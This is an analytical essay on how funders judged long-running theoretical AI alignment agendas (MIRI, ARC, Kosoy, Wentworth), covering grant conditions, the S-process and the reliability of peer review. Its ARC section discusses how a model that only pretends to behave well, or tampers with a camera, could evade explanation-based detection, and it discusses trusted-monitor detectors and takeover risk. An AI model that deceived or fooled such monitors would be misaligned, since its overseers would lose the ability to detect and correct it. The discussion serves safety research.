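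The argument about compromise applies to a panel that makes the funding decision, but the philosopher was asking for a panel that assesses the research, and one of her opponents admitted that he had been confusing the two. A funder can collect several independent opinions and still let one person decide. Open Philanthropy did roughly this in 2016, so hits-based giving can't be a reason against it.

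Her opponents also argued that no suitable experts existed. They said AI alignment had no agreed problems or methods, and machine learning researchers knew more about near-term practicality than about the risks of much more capable systems. This is a better argument, but it also undermines the case for enlarging the grant. Open Philanthropy had just done so because of a machine learning researcher's opinion, and had cited that person's standing among other machine learning researchers as a reason to trust it. If such people couldn't judge the work, one favourable opinion shouldn't have counted for much. Her opponents could reply that an outsider can judge a theorem but not its relevance to AI risk. In that case, the review did not resolve Open Philanthropy's doubts about relevance.

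The philosopher's answer was that reviewers can ask whether an idea is worth pursuing without deciding whether it is true. Her example was Alfred Wegener, who proposed continental drift in 1912. She thought many geologists were wrong to reject the theory so early, because it offered clear lines of research despite its serious problems. Her example also shows that experts can fail to judge an idea on its promise. A panel of geologists in 1912 might well have turned Wegener down, unless they had been firmly told to consider only whether his idea deserved more work.

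**Would an open call have found better researchers?** She pointed out that nobody had shown MIRI's staff to be the best people for the job. One defender replied that a large pot of money would prompt researchers to claim their existing work was already alignment research. He thought long private conversations with promising groups would attract more of the right work than a public announcement. Both concerns are reasonable. People do relabel their projects to suit funders, but a funder who relies on private conversations will mostly hear from people it already knows. Phased funding, which she also suggested, avoids most of this disagreement. It requires only that the funder check progress before committing more money, not an open call or a consensus about the field. Open Philanthropy had planned such a check in 2016, but then made a grant whose term extended past the planned check.

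The philosopher had found no journal articles by MIRI since 2015, though she corrected herself about some conference papers from 2016. Another participant argued that conference papers matter more than journals in computer science. From a rough comparison, he thought MIRI published about as much per person as Norwegian computer scientists, who each produce between half a paper and one paper a year. She replied that a few papers in two or three years was not much for an effective research group. Others said that MIRI existed partly to free researchers from the pressure to publish. Nobody in this exchange had a way to judge the work's value for AI safety from a count of papers, and the 2016 conditions did not mention publications.

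She had the stronger argument about whether Open Philanthropy should have published its reasons. Even a participant who agreed with Open Philanthropy about panels thought that hits-based giving did not answer the complaint about transparency. Open Philanthropy had written that it wouldn't always convince readers but aimed to tell them the main pros and cons, the key premises, the process, and what they could do to reach a confident view of their own. The 2017 write-up does reasonably well on the first three but badly on the last, because readers who wanted to check the main new reason for the grant could not read the review or question its author.

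Open Philanthropy may have had a good excuse for not publishing the review, since reviewers are often more candid in private and a leading researcher might be easy to recognise from the way they argue. But it had published anonymised reviews in 2016, including critical ones, and it could have asked this reviewer for a short statement of what made logical induction impressive. One defender said that the 2017 write-up needed to cover only what had changed since the first. That is fair, but the review was what had changed, so the write-up needed to cover it.

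### Was the grant too large?

The philosopher also compared the 2017 grant with the starting grants of the European Research Council (ERC), a prestigious public funder. MIRI was getting more than twice the value of an ERC starting grant, which is about €1.5 million. The comparison is weaker than it looks because each ERC grant funds one investigator with a small team, while MIRI is an organisation that also pays for offices, fundraising and security.

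By her account, €1.5 million usually supports a team of five for five years, or €60,000 per person per year (about $72,000 at the exchange rate of the time). In 2016 Soares expected a budget of $3 million to $4 million to cover 13 to 17 researchers and their support staff, or roughly $230,000 per researcher. The 2017 grant would therefore have paid for about five researchers a year, the same size of team as an ERC grant, at around three times the cost per person. Some of the difference is because ERC teams often include doctoral students and work at universities that already have buildings and administrators.

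Comparing yearly amounts makes the grant look more generous, if anything. An ERC grant of this kind averages €300,000 a year, and MIRI's $1.25 million a year was about three and a half times that. The philosopher's "seven times" overstates how fast Open Philanthropy's support was growing, because it compares a three-year grant with a one-year grant. The yearly amount grew by a factor of two and a half. Open Philanthropy was also giving comparable or much larger sums to other groups, including $5.6 million to a new centre at Berkeley and $30 million to OpenAI.

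So the grant wasn't absurdly large for an organisation of MIRI's size. It is more useful to compare how closely the two funders examine a project before paying for it. An ERC applicant has to persuade a panel to get €1.5 million. MIRI went through an unusually demanding review for $500,000, with mostly unfavourable results, and then needed one enthusiastic reader to get $3.75 million.

### The committee

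Before the next renewal, Open Philanthropy set up a committee to recommend grant amounts for several of its largest grantees in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Previously, one programme officer had recommended the amount. According to Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support*, the members were its own staff and trusted outside advisers who knew the organisations. Open Philanthropy didn't name them.

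The members read the grantees' submissions and met to discuss them. Each member then said how they would divide a fixed budget among the grantees, with the option of saving some for later. Open Philanthropy averaged the answers.

Open Philanthropy said frankly that it wanted a committee because it found it hard to decide how much each organisation should get and didn't think it was providing enough oversight given how much of their funding it supplied. It added that individual donors sometimes assumed its investigations were deeper than they were. This comes close to conceding part of the philosopher's complaint, although nothing suggests that her criticism led to the change. The committee was also hard to reconcile with the earlier advice to keep decision-makers few. Open Philanthropy averaged the answers instead of taking a majority vote because it wanted to make its decisions less idiosyncratic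 without giving up bold individual judgments.

Because the members' allocations are averaged, a grantee loses all its money only if every member votes for zero or someone overrides the result. If five members are dividing $20 million, and four would give a grantee nothing while the fifth would give it $5 million, the grantee receives $1 million. A majority vote would end the grant. Averaging may help avoid missing a rare success, but it is a poor way to enforce a condition for renewal.

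In 2016, Open Philanthropy had asked how MIRI's research compared with other research on AI risk, but the committee compared MIRI with other large grantees in the effective altruism community. The amounts also depended on the budget the members had to divide, so a larger grant did not necessarily mean that anyone's opinion of MIRI had improved. Open Philanthropy described the members as "a small set of close-in people", and averaging could not remove any bias they shared in favour of MIRI.

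### The 2019 and 2020 grants

The committee made its first grant to MIRI in February 2019, and Open Philanthropy added more money that November. By then, more than two years had passed since the 2016 grant, and the conditions should have applied in full. Yet Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* does not reassess the research. Open Philanthropy wrote that it saw the basic pros and cons much as it had in earlier write-ups, and that the committee's aggregated judgments had determined the amount. MIRI planned to use the money for alignment research, a summer fellows programme, workshops and internships.

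A year later Open Philanthropy used almost the same words to explain a grant nearly three times as large. Good Ventures contributed $6,243,750 of it, according to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)*. The rest was to come from a new partnership with Ben Delo, co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX. Open Philanthropy later dropped the partnership, and MIRI reported that other funders covered his share. MIRI also announced $300,000 from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, half of what it had expected, and $100,000 from the LTFF.

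| Condition from 2016 | What Open Philanthropy cited in 2017 | What it cited in 2019 and 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| A stronger, easier-to-evaluate case for relevance | A very positive but unpublished review of logical induction | Nothing new |
| Impressive machine-learning results | None | None |
| New impact of another kind | None | Planned activities, but no results |

The later grants can be read charitably. Open Philanthropy referred to its earlier write-ups, including the one from 2017, in which it said the case for a large success had become much more robust. It may have decided that MIRI had already met the first condition and didn't need to meet it again. The committee may also have discussed unpublished evidence, since MIRI submitted material to it.

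This reading partly explains the decision to renew but explains very little of the growth. Doubts about agent foundations led Open Philanthropy to limit its grant in 2016. It was still sceptical in 2017, and in 2019 and 2020 it said its view was broadly the same. Perhaps MIRI could now use more money, or Open Philanthropy had more to give and so accepted grants it would once have considered too weak. Either would be a respectable reason. But a funder that lowers its standard without saying so is lenient, even if the lower standard is better. On the published evidence, the 2019 renewal was probably lenient and the 2020 increase clearly was.

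### What happened to the research

MIRI's research became harder for outsiders to assess. In 2018 it announced that it would keep new results private by default, partly so that its researchers could pursue ideas without first worrying whether publishing them would speed up dangerous AI. The policy mainly concerned new lines of research MIRI had begun alongside its agent foundations work, some of which remained public.

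This made the first of the 2016 conditions much harder to meet in public. Open Philanthropy had asked for a case that was easier to evaluate, and MIRI had chosen to publish less. That choice may have been right if MIRI was right about the danger. A funder could still have had a few people read the private work under a promise of secrecy. If Open Philanthropy did anything like this, it didn't say so when it explained the 2019 and 2020 grants.

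At the end of 2020, MIRI reported that its main private research effort had largely stalled and that it was reconsidering its strategy. Open Philanthropy had made its largest grant to MIRI that February. This suggests that a thorough reassessment in early 2020 would have been worthwhile, because research usually stalls gradually and MIRI's staff could probably have described the difficulties if asked. It doesn't prove the 2016 reviewers right about agent foundations, since the work they read was not the work that stalled.

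MIRI kept its agent foundations team longer, until 2024. Early that year, it put policy and public communication ahead of research because it no longer expected alignment research to succeed in time to prevent a catastrophe. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues for an international halt to the development of superintelligent AI. MIRI now works mainly to bring about that halt.

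MIRI therefore ended the agenda itself. Open Philanthropy's last large grant was general support, which MIRI could redirect as it liked, and Open Philanthropy never published a decision that agent foundations had failed. It closed the committee in February 2022, two years after the committee's last award to MIRI. A critic of Open Philanthropy later listed MIRI among the groups that could no longer get its money. Even if that is true, it wouldn't show that Open Philanthropy had finally applied the conditions it wrote in 2016, because funders refuse requests for many reasons.

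### Patience or leniency?

A patient funder and a lenient one can look the same for years, because both keep paying for work that hasn't succeeded. The case for patience was respectable. A member of MIRI's board had argued in public that, in a field without agreed foundations, good ideas can take years to become clear to anyone but the people working on them. Researchers who must constantly satisfy funders may choose problems that are easy to explain over the ones they think matter most. On this view, secure funding might produce more wasted work on average but also more of the rare discoveries that justify the whole effort.

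One donor to MIRI described an experience that supports this. MIRI's researchers repeatedly failed to explain to him why decision theory mattered for AI safety, then succeeded more than a year later. A funder who had stopped listening after the first few attempts would have missed the successful explanation. But he also took their failures to explain other ideas as some evidence against those ideas, since natural and correct ideas tend to be easier to explain. That seems right, and a funder can be patient while gradually losing hope. If a good agenda has, say, a 70% chance of remaining unclear after a year and a bad one has a 90% chance, another year of confusion should lower the funder's odds that the agenda is good by about a fifth. After five such years, if they are independent, the odds are less than a third of what they were.

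It also requires some idea of what the funder is waiting for. In 2016 Open Philanthropy could say what it was waiting for and when it planned to check. Its comparison of hits-based giving to venture capital supports this requirement, since investors who expect most companies to fail usually provide money in stages and want to see progress before the next one. Open Philanthropy also hoped for a world in which better ideas gain support "as more work is done and value is demonstrated". By 2019 it had replaced the scheduled test with a vote on amounts, and it never said publicly what result would lead it to stop.

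A lenient grant can still have a high expected value, and MIRI's later disappointment with its own research doesn't show that supporting it was a mistake. But Open Philanthropy could easily have been patient without being lenient. It could have written in 2019 that the first test had been too strict for research this speculative, explained what it now expected by 2021, and paid for two more years.

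## How were other long-running theoretical agendas judged?

Open Philanthropy wrote down what MIRI had to show, though it later stopped checking. There is much less public information about how funders judged three other long-running theoretical agendas: ARC's work on heuristic arguments, Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda and John Wentworth's work on natural abstractions. SFF has funded both Kosoy and Wentworth, and the LTFF has funded Wentworth. These funders make decisions differently from Open Philanthropy, and a different procedure can change which agendas survive even when nobody's opinion of the research changes.

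### How the S-process divides money

SFF calls its procedure the S-process, short for "simulation process", and calls its evaluators recommenders. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes roughly these steps:

1. For each applicant, every recommender draws a curve showing how valuable the next dollar would be, given how much the applicant already has.
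2. The recommenders discuss the applications and revise their curves.
3. The funder draws similar curves for the recommenders, showing how valuable it would be to let each of them direct another dollar.
4. A program turns all the curves into recommended grants.
5. The funder makes final adjustments.

Lightcone Commons, a new donation platform, also uses the S-process. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who has been an SFF recommender several times, explains the calculation in simple terms. Participants take turns giving to whichever remaining option they value most. He says they can game the system a little, but not without making it obvious.

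Suppose a funder has $400,000 and trusts two recommenders, Ann and Ben, equally, so each directs $200,000. The applicants are a theory group and a training programme. The invented numbers below show how much each recommender values a dollar in each successive block of $100,000.

| Block of $100,000 | Ann: theory | Ann: training | Ben: theory | Ben: training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 5 | 0 | 8 |
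| Second | 5 | 4 | 0 | 7 |
| Third | 2 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Fourth | 1 | 2 | 0 | 5 |

Ann goes first and gives $100,000 to the theory group, because that grant is worth 6 to her and the same grant to the training programme is worth 5. Ben gives $100,000 to the training programme. A second $100,000 is worth 5 to Ann if it goes to the theory group and 4 if it goes to the training programme, so she chooses theory again. Ben chooses training again. Each applicant ends up with $200,000, although Ben thinks the theory group is worthless.

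Open Philanthropy's committee would have asked Ann and Ben how each would divide the whole $400,000. Ann would have split it evenly and Ben would have given it all to the training programme, so the theory group would have received the average, $100,000. A funder could also average the curves before spending anything. The theory group's first block would then be worth 3 and the training programme's fourth block 3.5, so the theory group would get nothing. The same two opinions produce a grant of $200,000, $100,000 or $0, depending on the rule.

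The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF)'s *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations announcement* describes the process as favouring projects that at least one recommender is excited about over projects that everyone is excited about. SFF deliberately built this form of hits-based giving into its algorithm. In 2025 it also created a simulated recommender that averaged everyone's curves, but this directed only $3.58 million of the $34.33 million that SFF recommended.

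The curves also show what would happen with a different budget. If Ann and Ben had $300,000 each, Ann would give her third block to the training programme, because she would then value it at 3 there and at 2 with the theory group. Ben would follow, and the theory group would still have $200,000. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) reports the results of a real calculation of this kind, for an extra $5 million and an extra $15 million.

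No step requires anyone to check whether the theory group did what it had promised. Ann can lower her curve if last year's results disappointed her, but she can also ignore them, and she may never have seen last year's application. The panel also changes a lot between rounds. Of the six recommenders named in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024), three were also on the 2025 list, and none of those three served on the six-person Main Track, which handled the largest share of the money that year. Some recommenders in both years stayed anonymous, so the overlap may be larger. A new panel should find it easier to end a grant because it has no earlier choice of its own to defend, but it also knows less about what the last panel hoped for.

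Recommenders don't have much time either. In 2025, twelve of them assessed a pool of applications that produced more than 80 grants. Mowshowitz (2025), a recommender, writes in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that he worked well beyond the required hours and still could not seriously investigate every promising application, so he relied heavily on rules of thumb. He also published his own views on many charities as advice to other donors, including a section on groups that do mathematics, decision theory and agent foundations. SFF's list gives each grant's amount and purpose but not the reasons for it.

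SFF also pays out some money before its recommenders finish, through faster awards called speculation grants. An applicant who gets one is guaranteed consideration in the main round, and still receives the full grant if the recommenders later settle on a smaller sum. For a small research group, the early award can matter more than the recommenders' later decision.

### The Long-Term Future Fund

The LTFF's procedure is simpler. A few fund managers score the applications, and the fund pays for the good ones as far as its budget allows. Most of its grants are small. A commenter on Wentworth's 2023 post *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* counted 135 AI safety grants by the LTFF in 2022, with a median of $19,000, and 53 by Open Philanthropy, with a median of $239,000. The commenter also said that the LTFF's grantmakers worked part-time.

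The LTFF could not review its grants as thoroughly as Open Philanthropy reviewed MIRI. Daniel Dewey spent 100 hours on MIRI's agenda, which at $100 an hour would have cost $10,000, more than half the LTFF's median grant of $19,000. The LTFF's part-time managers also approved 135 grants a year, about one every three days, and had to handle the applications they rejected. They probably judged the applicant more than the theorems.

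The LTFF has sometimes explained its decisions. It has published payout reports and a database of grants. In July 2023, someone speaking for the fund said it was preparing a report that would give reasons for some of the past year's grants.

Wentworth's post also shows that a renewal can fail for reasons unrelated to the research. For several years, he wrote, grantmakers had told him that they had more money than promising projects. Within a month or two this reversed, and he heard that the LTFF could no longer afford all the grants it wanted to make. A researcher who applied in 2021 and again in late 2023 with equally good results could therefore have succeeded the first time and failed the second. The LTFF also wasn't fully independent of Open Philanthropy. Participants in the discussion estimated that Open Philanthropy supplied 40% to two-thirds of its money, although one of them thought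 the LTFF's decisions were fairly independent.

### ARC and heuristic arguments

A heuristic argument supports an estimate without proving it. About 1 in 14 numbers near a million is prime. If the primality of *n* and of *n* + 2 were independent, both would be prime for about 1 in 200 values of *n*. They aren't quite independent, since the two numbers are either both odd or both even. Correcting for this and similar dependencies raises the estimate to about 1 in 145. The same reasoning predicts that there are infinitely many such pairs. Nobody has proved this, but mathematicians generally find the argument convincing.

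ARC hopes to do the same for neural networks. While a network trains, an automated search would build an explanation of its behaviour in a formal language that ARC still has to develop. Humans couldn't read the explanation, but a program could use it to estimate the probability of a rare disaster, or to detect that a network was behaving well for a different reason than it did during training.

ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* (2022) divides an earlier version of this plan into three challenges: formalising heuristic arguments, finding specific enough explanations for important behaviours, and checking whether a particular case of a behaviour happens because of a particular explanation. ARC expected significant progress on the first and third within six months and called the second the main technical risk. According to a former employee, by 2025 the attempt to formalise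 heuristic arguments in general had not got very far, and ARC had made it a lower priority to concentrate on neural networks. No funder is known to have made support conditional on the six-month forecast, but any that did would have had good reason to ask questions in 2023.

ARC's current target is easier to check. *Heuristic explanations*, an entry in an online review of alignment research, describes it as predicting the properties of a network's outputs at least as accurately as sampling, which means running the network on many random inputs and counting the results. If a network outputs "yes" about half the time, 10,000 runs will typically give an estimate within about half a percentage point of the truth. ARC wants to match or beat that accuracy by analysing the network's weights, without using more computing time. The method would be most useful for rare events, since 10,000 runs will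 almost certainly miss something that happens once in a billion. ARC has published a progress update by Eric Neyman on competing with sampling, as well as the public contest on random networks. But it can't yet explain even its AlgZoo models, a collection of very small trained networks, and it says doing so would be a huge milestone.

The former employee, David Matolcsi, worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), he writes that he left very sceptical of the full plan, but thought it had a decent chance of producing a useful practical technique.

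His biggest worry was about facts that have no explanation inside the network. GPT-2, an early language model, follows "Barack" with "Obama" because the two words usually appear together in its training text, and its weights contain no further explanation. ARC therefore has to take some regularities as given in its explanations. But a model behaving nicely whenever we ask it to is also a regularity, and an explanation that takes this as given can't reveal that the model is only pretending.

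ARC hoped to avoid drawing a line between the two by giving the search a limited computing budget and rewarding it for explaining what mattered most. Matolcsi didn't see how to design the reward. He imagined a model that has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth but has no theory connecting these facts. A search for deeper explanations might use up its budget rediscovering Newton's law of gravity, which the model itself never learned, and never look for deception. The search would have to stick to what the model has learned, and he wasn't sure that this idea made sense.

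One proposed way around this was to assume that ARC already had a slow but reliable detector of catastrophic actions. A weaker, trusted model might serve as the detector if it had much longer to think than the model it was checking. The search could then focus on explaining why the detector rarely raised an alarm. Matolcsi thought this might help in theory, but said ARC had no plan for tracing the detector's signal back to the relevant parts of the stronger model.

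Matolcsi also worried about explanations that appeal to goals. Food is on a shop's shelves in the morning because the shop employs competent people to put it there, and this is a good explanation. But if an AI system guards a diamond and a camera shows the diamond in its vault, "A competent AI wants the camera to show a diamond" also explains the picture, and it would be just as true if the AI had tampered with the camera. ARC can't ban such explanations, because the world is full of people and machines pursuing goals, and he never learned how much of an explanation could safely appeal to them.

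After discussing the critique with others, someone at ARC conceded in 2025 that no realistic use of the research could avoid the problem of unexplained regularities. They still thought the problem would be easier to solve once ARC had a working notion of explanation, but agreed that ARC should, to some extent, work on both at the same time.

A longer reply from 2026, apparently by Christiano, describes a different plan. ARC now wants to explain everything a network computes and to accept brute facts only about data from outside, such as which names appear in human writing. A chess program's chance of winning after losing its queen would no longer count as a brute fact. ARC should be able to calculate it from the program and its opponent more accurately than by playing out a number of games.

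The reply describes the new plan using a family of estimators, G*ₘ*(*X* | π), where *X* is the quantity to estimate, *m* is the computing budget and π is the explanation. For a random network, π can be empty because there is no learned structure to explain. For a trained network with a trillion parameters, ARC hopes for one explanation of about the same size that helps with almost any typical question about the network. The explanation can omit minor details because the estimator can work them out given more time. With such an explanation, ARC would not need to decide in advance which behaviours deserve explaining.

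This answers Matolcsi's objection about the search budget by making a much bolder claim. The reply more or less admits this when it says that the changes make the agenda look far more ambitious and move the difficulty to its earlier steps. The bolder claim is at least easier to test, because if ARC can't explain a network that works in a purely computational setting such as chess, it can no longer say that the behaviour was an inexplicable fact about the world. Matolcsi replied that he no longer followed the work closely enough to comment, so he hasn't given the new plan the same scrutiny.

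Matolcsi's critique has some of the value of an outside review, since it is detailed, technical and public. ARC supported him in writing it, links to it from its own website and recommends it to people who want to understand the objections, which is more openness to criticism than most funders ask for. But Matolcsi says he never fully understood how Christiano and his colleague Mark Xu thought about the agenda, despite working there for 15 months and volunteering to write it up. A review panel with a few days to read the papers would have had much less chance of understanding it.

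Working at ARC doesn't lead everyone to the same view of the agenda. Another researcher, who had vocally criticized it, spent about three months there and later published *Steelmanning heuristic arguments*, introducing it as a nuanced "I was wrong" post.

The two sides also disagree about the odds. Matolcsi had the impression that people at ARC usually gave the ambitious plan a 10% to 20% chance of succeeding, and his own estimate was much lower. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano puts the chance of achieving ARC's most ambitious goals in time at about 10%. He thinks ARC's work over the next few years, including its smaller benefits, might cut the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20% to 19.6%. A funder who put the chance of success at 1% would expect about a tenth as much benefit from the main plan as Christiano does. Such a funder might still support ARC, but would want to compare it much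 more carefully with other options.

Open Philanthropy gave ARC general support in 2022. ARC isn't on SFF's published list of 2025 grants, which may only mean that it didn't apply. No funder is known to have published a detailed assessment of ARC's progress, or to have increased, cut or refused its funding because of Matolcsi's critique.

ARC itself has come closest to setting a stopping condition. Christiano says that because ARC is now making a specific and falsifiable bet, there is a "significant probability" that it will know within 6 to 12 months if it has failed. The bet has two parts. He is confident that everything a computer does has a good explanation, but gives less than even odds that finding these explanations for neural networks is tractable. ARC says it is prepared to abandon any method that doesn't scale as well as training does. A funder could use these statements to ask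 ARC specific questions in 2027. Meanwhile, ARC is hiring and expects to grow quickly.

### Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda

Learning theory is the branch of mathematics that studies how fast a learner can improve. In a typical theorem, a program with enough experience does almost as well as if it had known from the start how its environment worked. Many such theorems assume that the true environment is one of the possibilities the program considers. That assumption is unrealistic for an AI system in the real world, because the world contains people, other AI systems and the AI system itself.

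Kosoy's approach allows hypotheses that describe only part of the world. For example, a hypothesis might specify only that a coin's probability of landing heads is between 40% and 70%. Suppose a program can choose a bet that pays $10 on heads, a bet that pays $10 on tails, or a certain $4.50. The heads bet is worth at least $4 on average and the tails bet at least $3, so a program that maximizes its guaranteed average payoff takes the $4.50. An ordinary Bayesian who considered every probability in that range equally likely would put heads at 55% and bet on it, expecting $5.50. Kosoy's program gives up some expected money for a guarantee that holds for every probability in the range.

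The larger aim is to define what it means for an AI system to be aligned with a person, so that someone could prove that a particular design is aligned. That aim is far removed from betting on coins. As with MIRI's agenda, checking the theorems doesn't settle whether they will ever apply to a system that anyone builds.

Open Philanthropy's 2016 review of MIRI included a draft by Kosoy on a related subject. Two academics and two of the funder's own advisers or staff reviewed it, which is more outside attention than most theoretical work received. Open Philanthropy described the reviews as very mixed and didn't publish them, so nobody else can compare the reviewers' objections with her later work.

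Her research programme is now called the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL). In 2025 SFF recommended $140,000 for it as general support, including a $50,000 speculation grant. Recommenders on two of SFF's three tracks directed money to it, as did the simulated recommender that used everyone's average. CORAL therefore had at least two supporters, although one could have been enough under SFF's process.

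SFF published no reasons for the award and set no public milestones. About three people work on the agenda full-time, so $140,000 would cover less than $50,000 each for a year. Coefficient Giving and two British government bodies have also supported the work, so a refusal by SFF alone would probably not have ended it. By the end of 2025 the research was continuing "with additional progress", according to *ALTER Israel semiannual update end of 2025* (2025), a newsletter from a nonprofit associated with Kosoy's research. An outsider can't tell from this whether the year went better or worse than her funders expected.

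### Wentworth's natural abstractions

Wentworth hopes that different minds tend to arrive at the same concepts because the world's structure makes some summaries better than others. If so, people could find human concepts inside an AI system and point to them when giving it instructions. If the system's concepts are completely alien, even a perfectly obedient system might misunderstand every instruction.

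He and his collaborator David Lorell have tried to make this precise. Suppose someone rolls a loaded die thousands of times and splits the results into two long lists. The die's bias has two useful properties. Anyone who knows the bias learns nothing more about one list by reading the other, and anyone can work out the bias quite accurately from either list alone.

Now suppose that one mind has a concept *A* with the first property and another mind has a concept *B* with the second. In an idealised case, where either list determines *B* exactly, there is a short proof that *A* determines *B*:

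1. Once *A* is fixed, the two lists are independent of each other.
2. A value of *B* calculated from the first list is therefore independent of a value calculated from the second.
3. But both calculations give the same *B*, and a quantity can be independent of itself only if it never varies.
4. So once *A* is fixed, *B* is fixed too.

The second mind's concept can therefore be translated from the first mind's, even if the two minds work in completely different ways. Real lists determine the bias only approximately, so a practical version needs to tolerate small errors. Whether the result matters for alignment depends on whether concepts such as "honesty" or "what the user wants" have these properties, which the die example can't show. Experiments on trained networks could at least test whether two of them share such concepts, and a funder could check the results between grants.

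In a 2023 post about grantmaking, Wentworth mentioned that his grant at the time came from the LTFF, but he didn't say what the fund had asked him to achieve. In 2025 SFF recommended separate grants for research led by him and by Lorell.

| SFF award in 2025 | Main Track | Freedom Track | Fairness Track | Simulated average | Total | Of which speculation grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wentworth | $108,000 | $120,000 | $0 | $30,000 | $258,000 | $200,000 |
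| Lorell | $80,000 | $110,000 | $0 | $40,000 | $230,000 | $130,000 |
| Kosoy's CORAL | $47,000 | $71,000 | $0 | $22,000 | $140,000 | $50,000 |

A zero doesn't necessarily mean that a recommender opposed the research. Applicants could flag their work for the Fairness Track, which had its own priorities, and a recommender in the S-process can also recommend nothing for an applicant because other people have already given it enough. The last column shows that Wentworth had secured more than three-quarters of his money that year before the twelve recommenders finished, and he would have kept it even if they had recommended nothing.

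The three awards totaled $628,000, less than 2% of what the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended in 2025. The recommenders therefore had little reason to spend much of their limited time on them, although at least one recommender, Nate Soares of MIRI, knew this kind of research well. SFF published no reasons or milestones for Wentworth and Lorell either, and no panel of outside experts is known to have reviewed the agenda as a whole. SFF plans to announce another $20 million to $40 million in grants in autumn 2026.

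### What each funder put in writing

Without a published test, outsiders can't show that an SFF renewal was lenient. That doesn't make SFF stricter than Open Philanthropy, which looks worse on this measure partly because it made promises that people could check.

ARC's agenda is about as ambitious as the others, yet ARC has said what it would count as a huge milestone and roughly when it might know that it had failed. A funder could have asked Kosoy and Wentworth to do the same, and let them choose the test. ARC's example suggests that a sensible test may be possible even for such speculative work, although one participant in the discussion under Wentworth's post argued that alignment research has no good signal of whether it is making progress, unlike cancer research, which has clinical trials.

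| Agenda | Funders | Reviewers | Published reasons | Stated stopping condition | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's agent foundations | Open Philanthropy, among others | Academics and advisers in 2016, one researcher in 2017, then a committee | Detailed in 2016, brief afterwards | New evidence of value after two years | Funding grew; MIRI closed the team in 2024 |
| ARC's heuristic arguments | Open Philanthropy, among others | No outside panel known; a former employee's public critique | No detailed assessment known | None known from a funder; ARC may know within 6 to 12 months if it has failed | Expanding in 2026 |
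| Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda | SFF, Coefficient Giving and two British government bodies | Four reviewers of one draft in 2016; SFF's recommenders in 2025 | None from SFF | None from SFF | $140,000 from SFF in 2025; work continuing at the end of that year |
| Wentworth's natural abstractions | LTFF and SFF | LTFF's fund managers; SFF's recommenders in 2025 | None from SFF; the LTFF has explained some of its grants | None from SFF | $488,000 from SFF in 2025, including Lorell's grant |

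## How much did the outcome depend on which reviewer was asked?

Arbitrariness is in principle easier to measure than leniency, because a funder could give the same agendas to two sets of equally qualified reviewers and count how often their decisions differ. No funder seems to have tried this with theoretical alignment research, but researchers have tried it with conference papers and public science grants. Their results show how much consistency ordinary peer review could have offered.

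### Two committees, the same papers

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, has twice tested how much its decisions depend on who reviews a paper. In 2021 its organisers chose a tenth of the submissions at random and sent each to two committees that didn't know about each other. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*, report that the committees disagreed about whether to accept 203 of 882 papers, or 23%. If the committees had accepted papers at random, at the same rate, they would have disagreed on about 35% of them.

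The 23% disagreement rate understates how much acceptance depended on the committee, because both committees rejected most papers and so agreed about many of them. When one committee accepted a paper, the other rejected it about half the time. Similarly, in the 2014 experiment, the committees disagreed about 26% of the 166 papers, and a different committee would have changed about half of the list of accepted papers.

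The committees agreed even less about which papers were exciting. NeurIPS picks its favourite papers for talks or "spotlights". One committee chose 29 and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists. Of the 51 papers that at least one committee wanted to highlight, the other committee rejected 26 outright.

Many of the disagreements were mild. When the organisers asked senior committee members about the disputed papers, in 48% of their responses they judged the paper borderline. But sometimes one committee had found an incorrect proof or very similar earlier work that the other had missed. For 24 papers, the two committees were each unanimous but reached opposite decisions. A funder who had consulted only one committee would have had no warning that another might have decided differently.

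More recent work suggests that little has changed. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, used public scores to estimate that two committees would disagree on 20% to 25% of papers submitted between 2017 and 2025 to ICLR, another large machine learning conference, with no clear trend. The estimate comes from a statistical model rather than an experiment, and it probably overstates how consistent reviewers are. When Huang tested the model against the 2021 experiment, leaving out withdrawn papers, it predicted 22% disagreement, while the true figure was 27%.

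Reviewers who reach the same decision may also have different reasons. *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) compared what the two NeurIPS committees wrote about the same accepted papers. Only one reviewer claim in eight had an exact match in the other committee's reviews, and one in three had a match at some level of detail. An AI model then checked the claims against the papers, and claims that both committees had made held up no better than the rest. This result is tentative because the model checked the published versions, in which authors might already have fixed some of the problems.

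### Grant proposals

Grant reviewers have a harder job than conference referees, because they judge work that applicants haven't done yet. In 1981 Jonathan Cole, Stephen Cole and Gary Simon published a study of 150 proposals to the US National Science Foundation (NSF), 50 each from chemical dynamics, economics and solid-state physics. The NSF had funded half of them. When new reviewers, about four per proposal, rated them again, a quarter of the proposals switched between the top and bottom halves of the ranking. Random rankings would have moved half of them. Cole, Cole and Simon concluded that whether a proposal was funded depended roughly half on merit and half on luck.

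Harnad (1985), in *Rational Disagreement in Peer Review*, thought this was exaggerated. The study had compared rankings, while NSF officials also read the reviewers' comments and chose from a full pool of proposals that didn't split neatly into halves. He argued that the "reversals" were only a dramatic way of describing correlations of 0.60 to 0.66 between the old and new average ratings. He was right about the arithmetic, because if ratings follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.62 means that about 29% of proposals will move from one half of the ranking to the other. Harnad also considered some disagreement healthy. In *Consensus and the reliability of peer-review evaluations*, Stephen Cole attributed low agreement to the weak consensus at the frontier of every science, not to biased reviewers.

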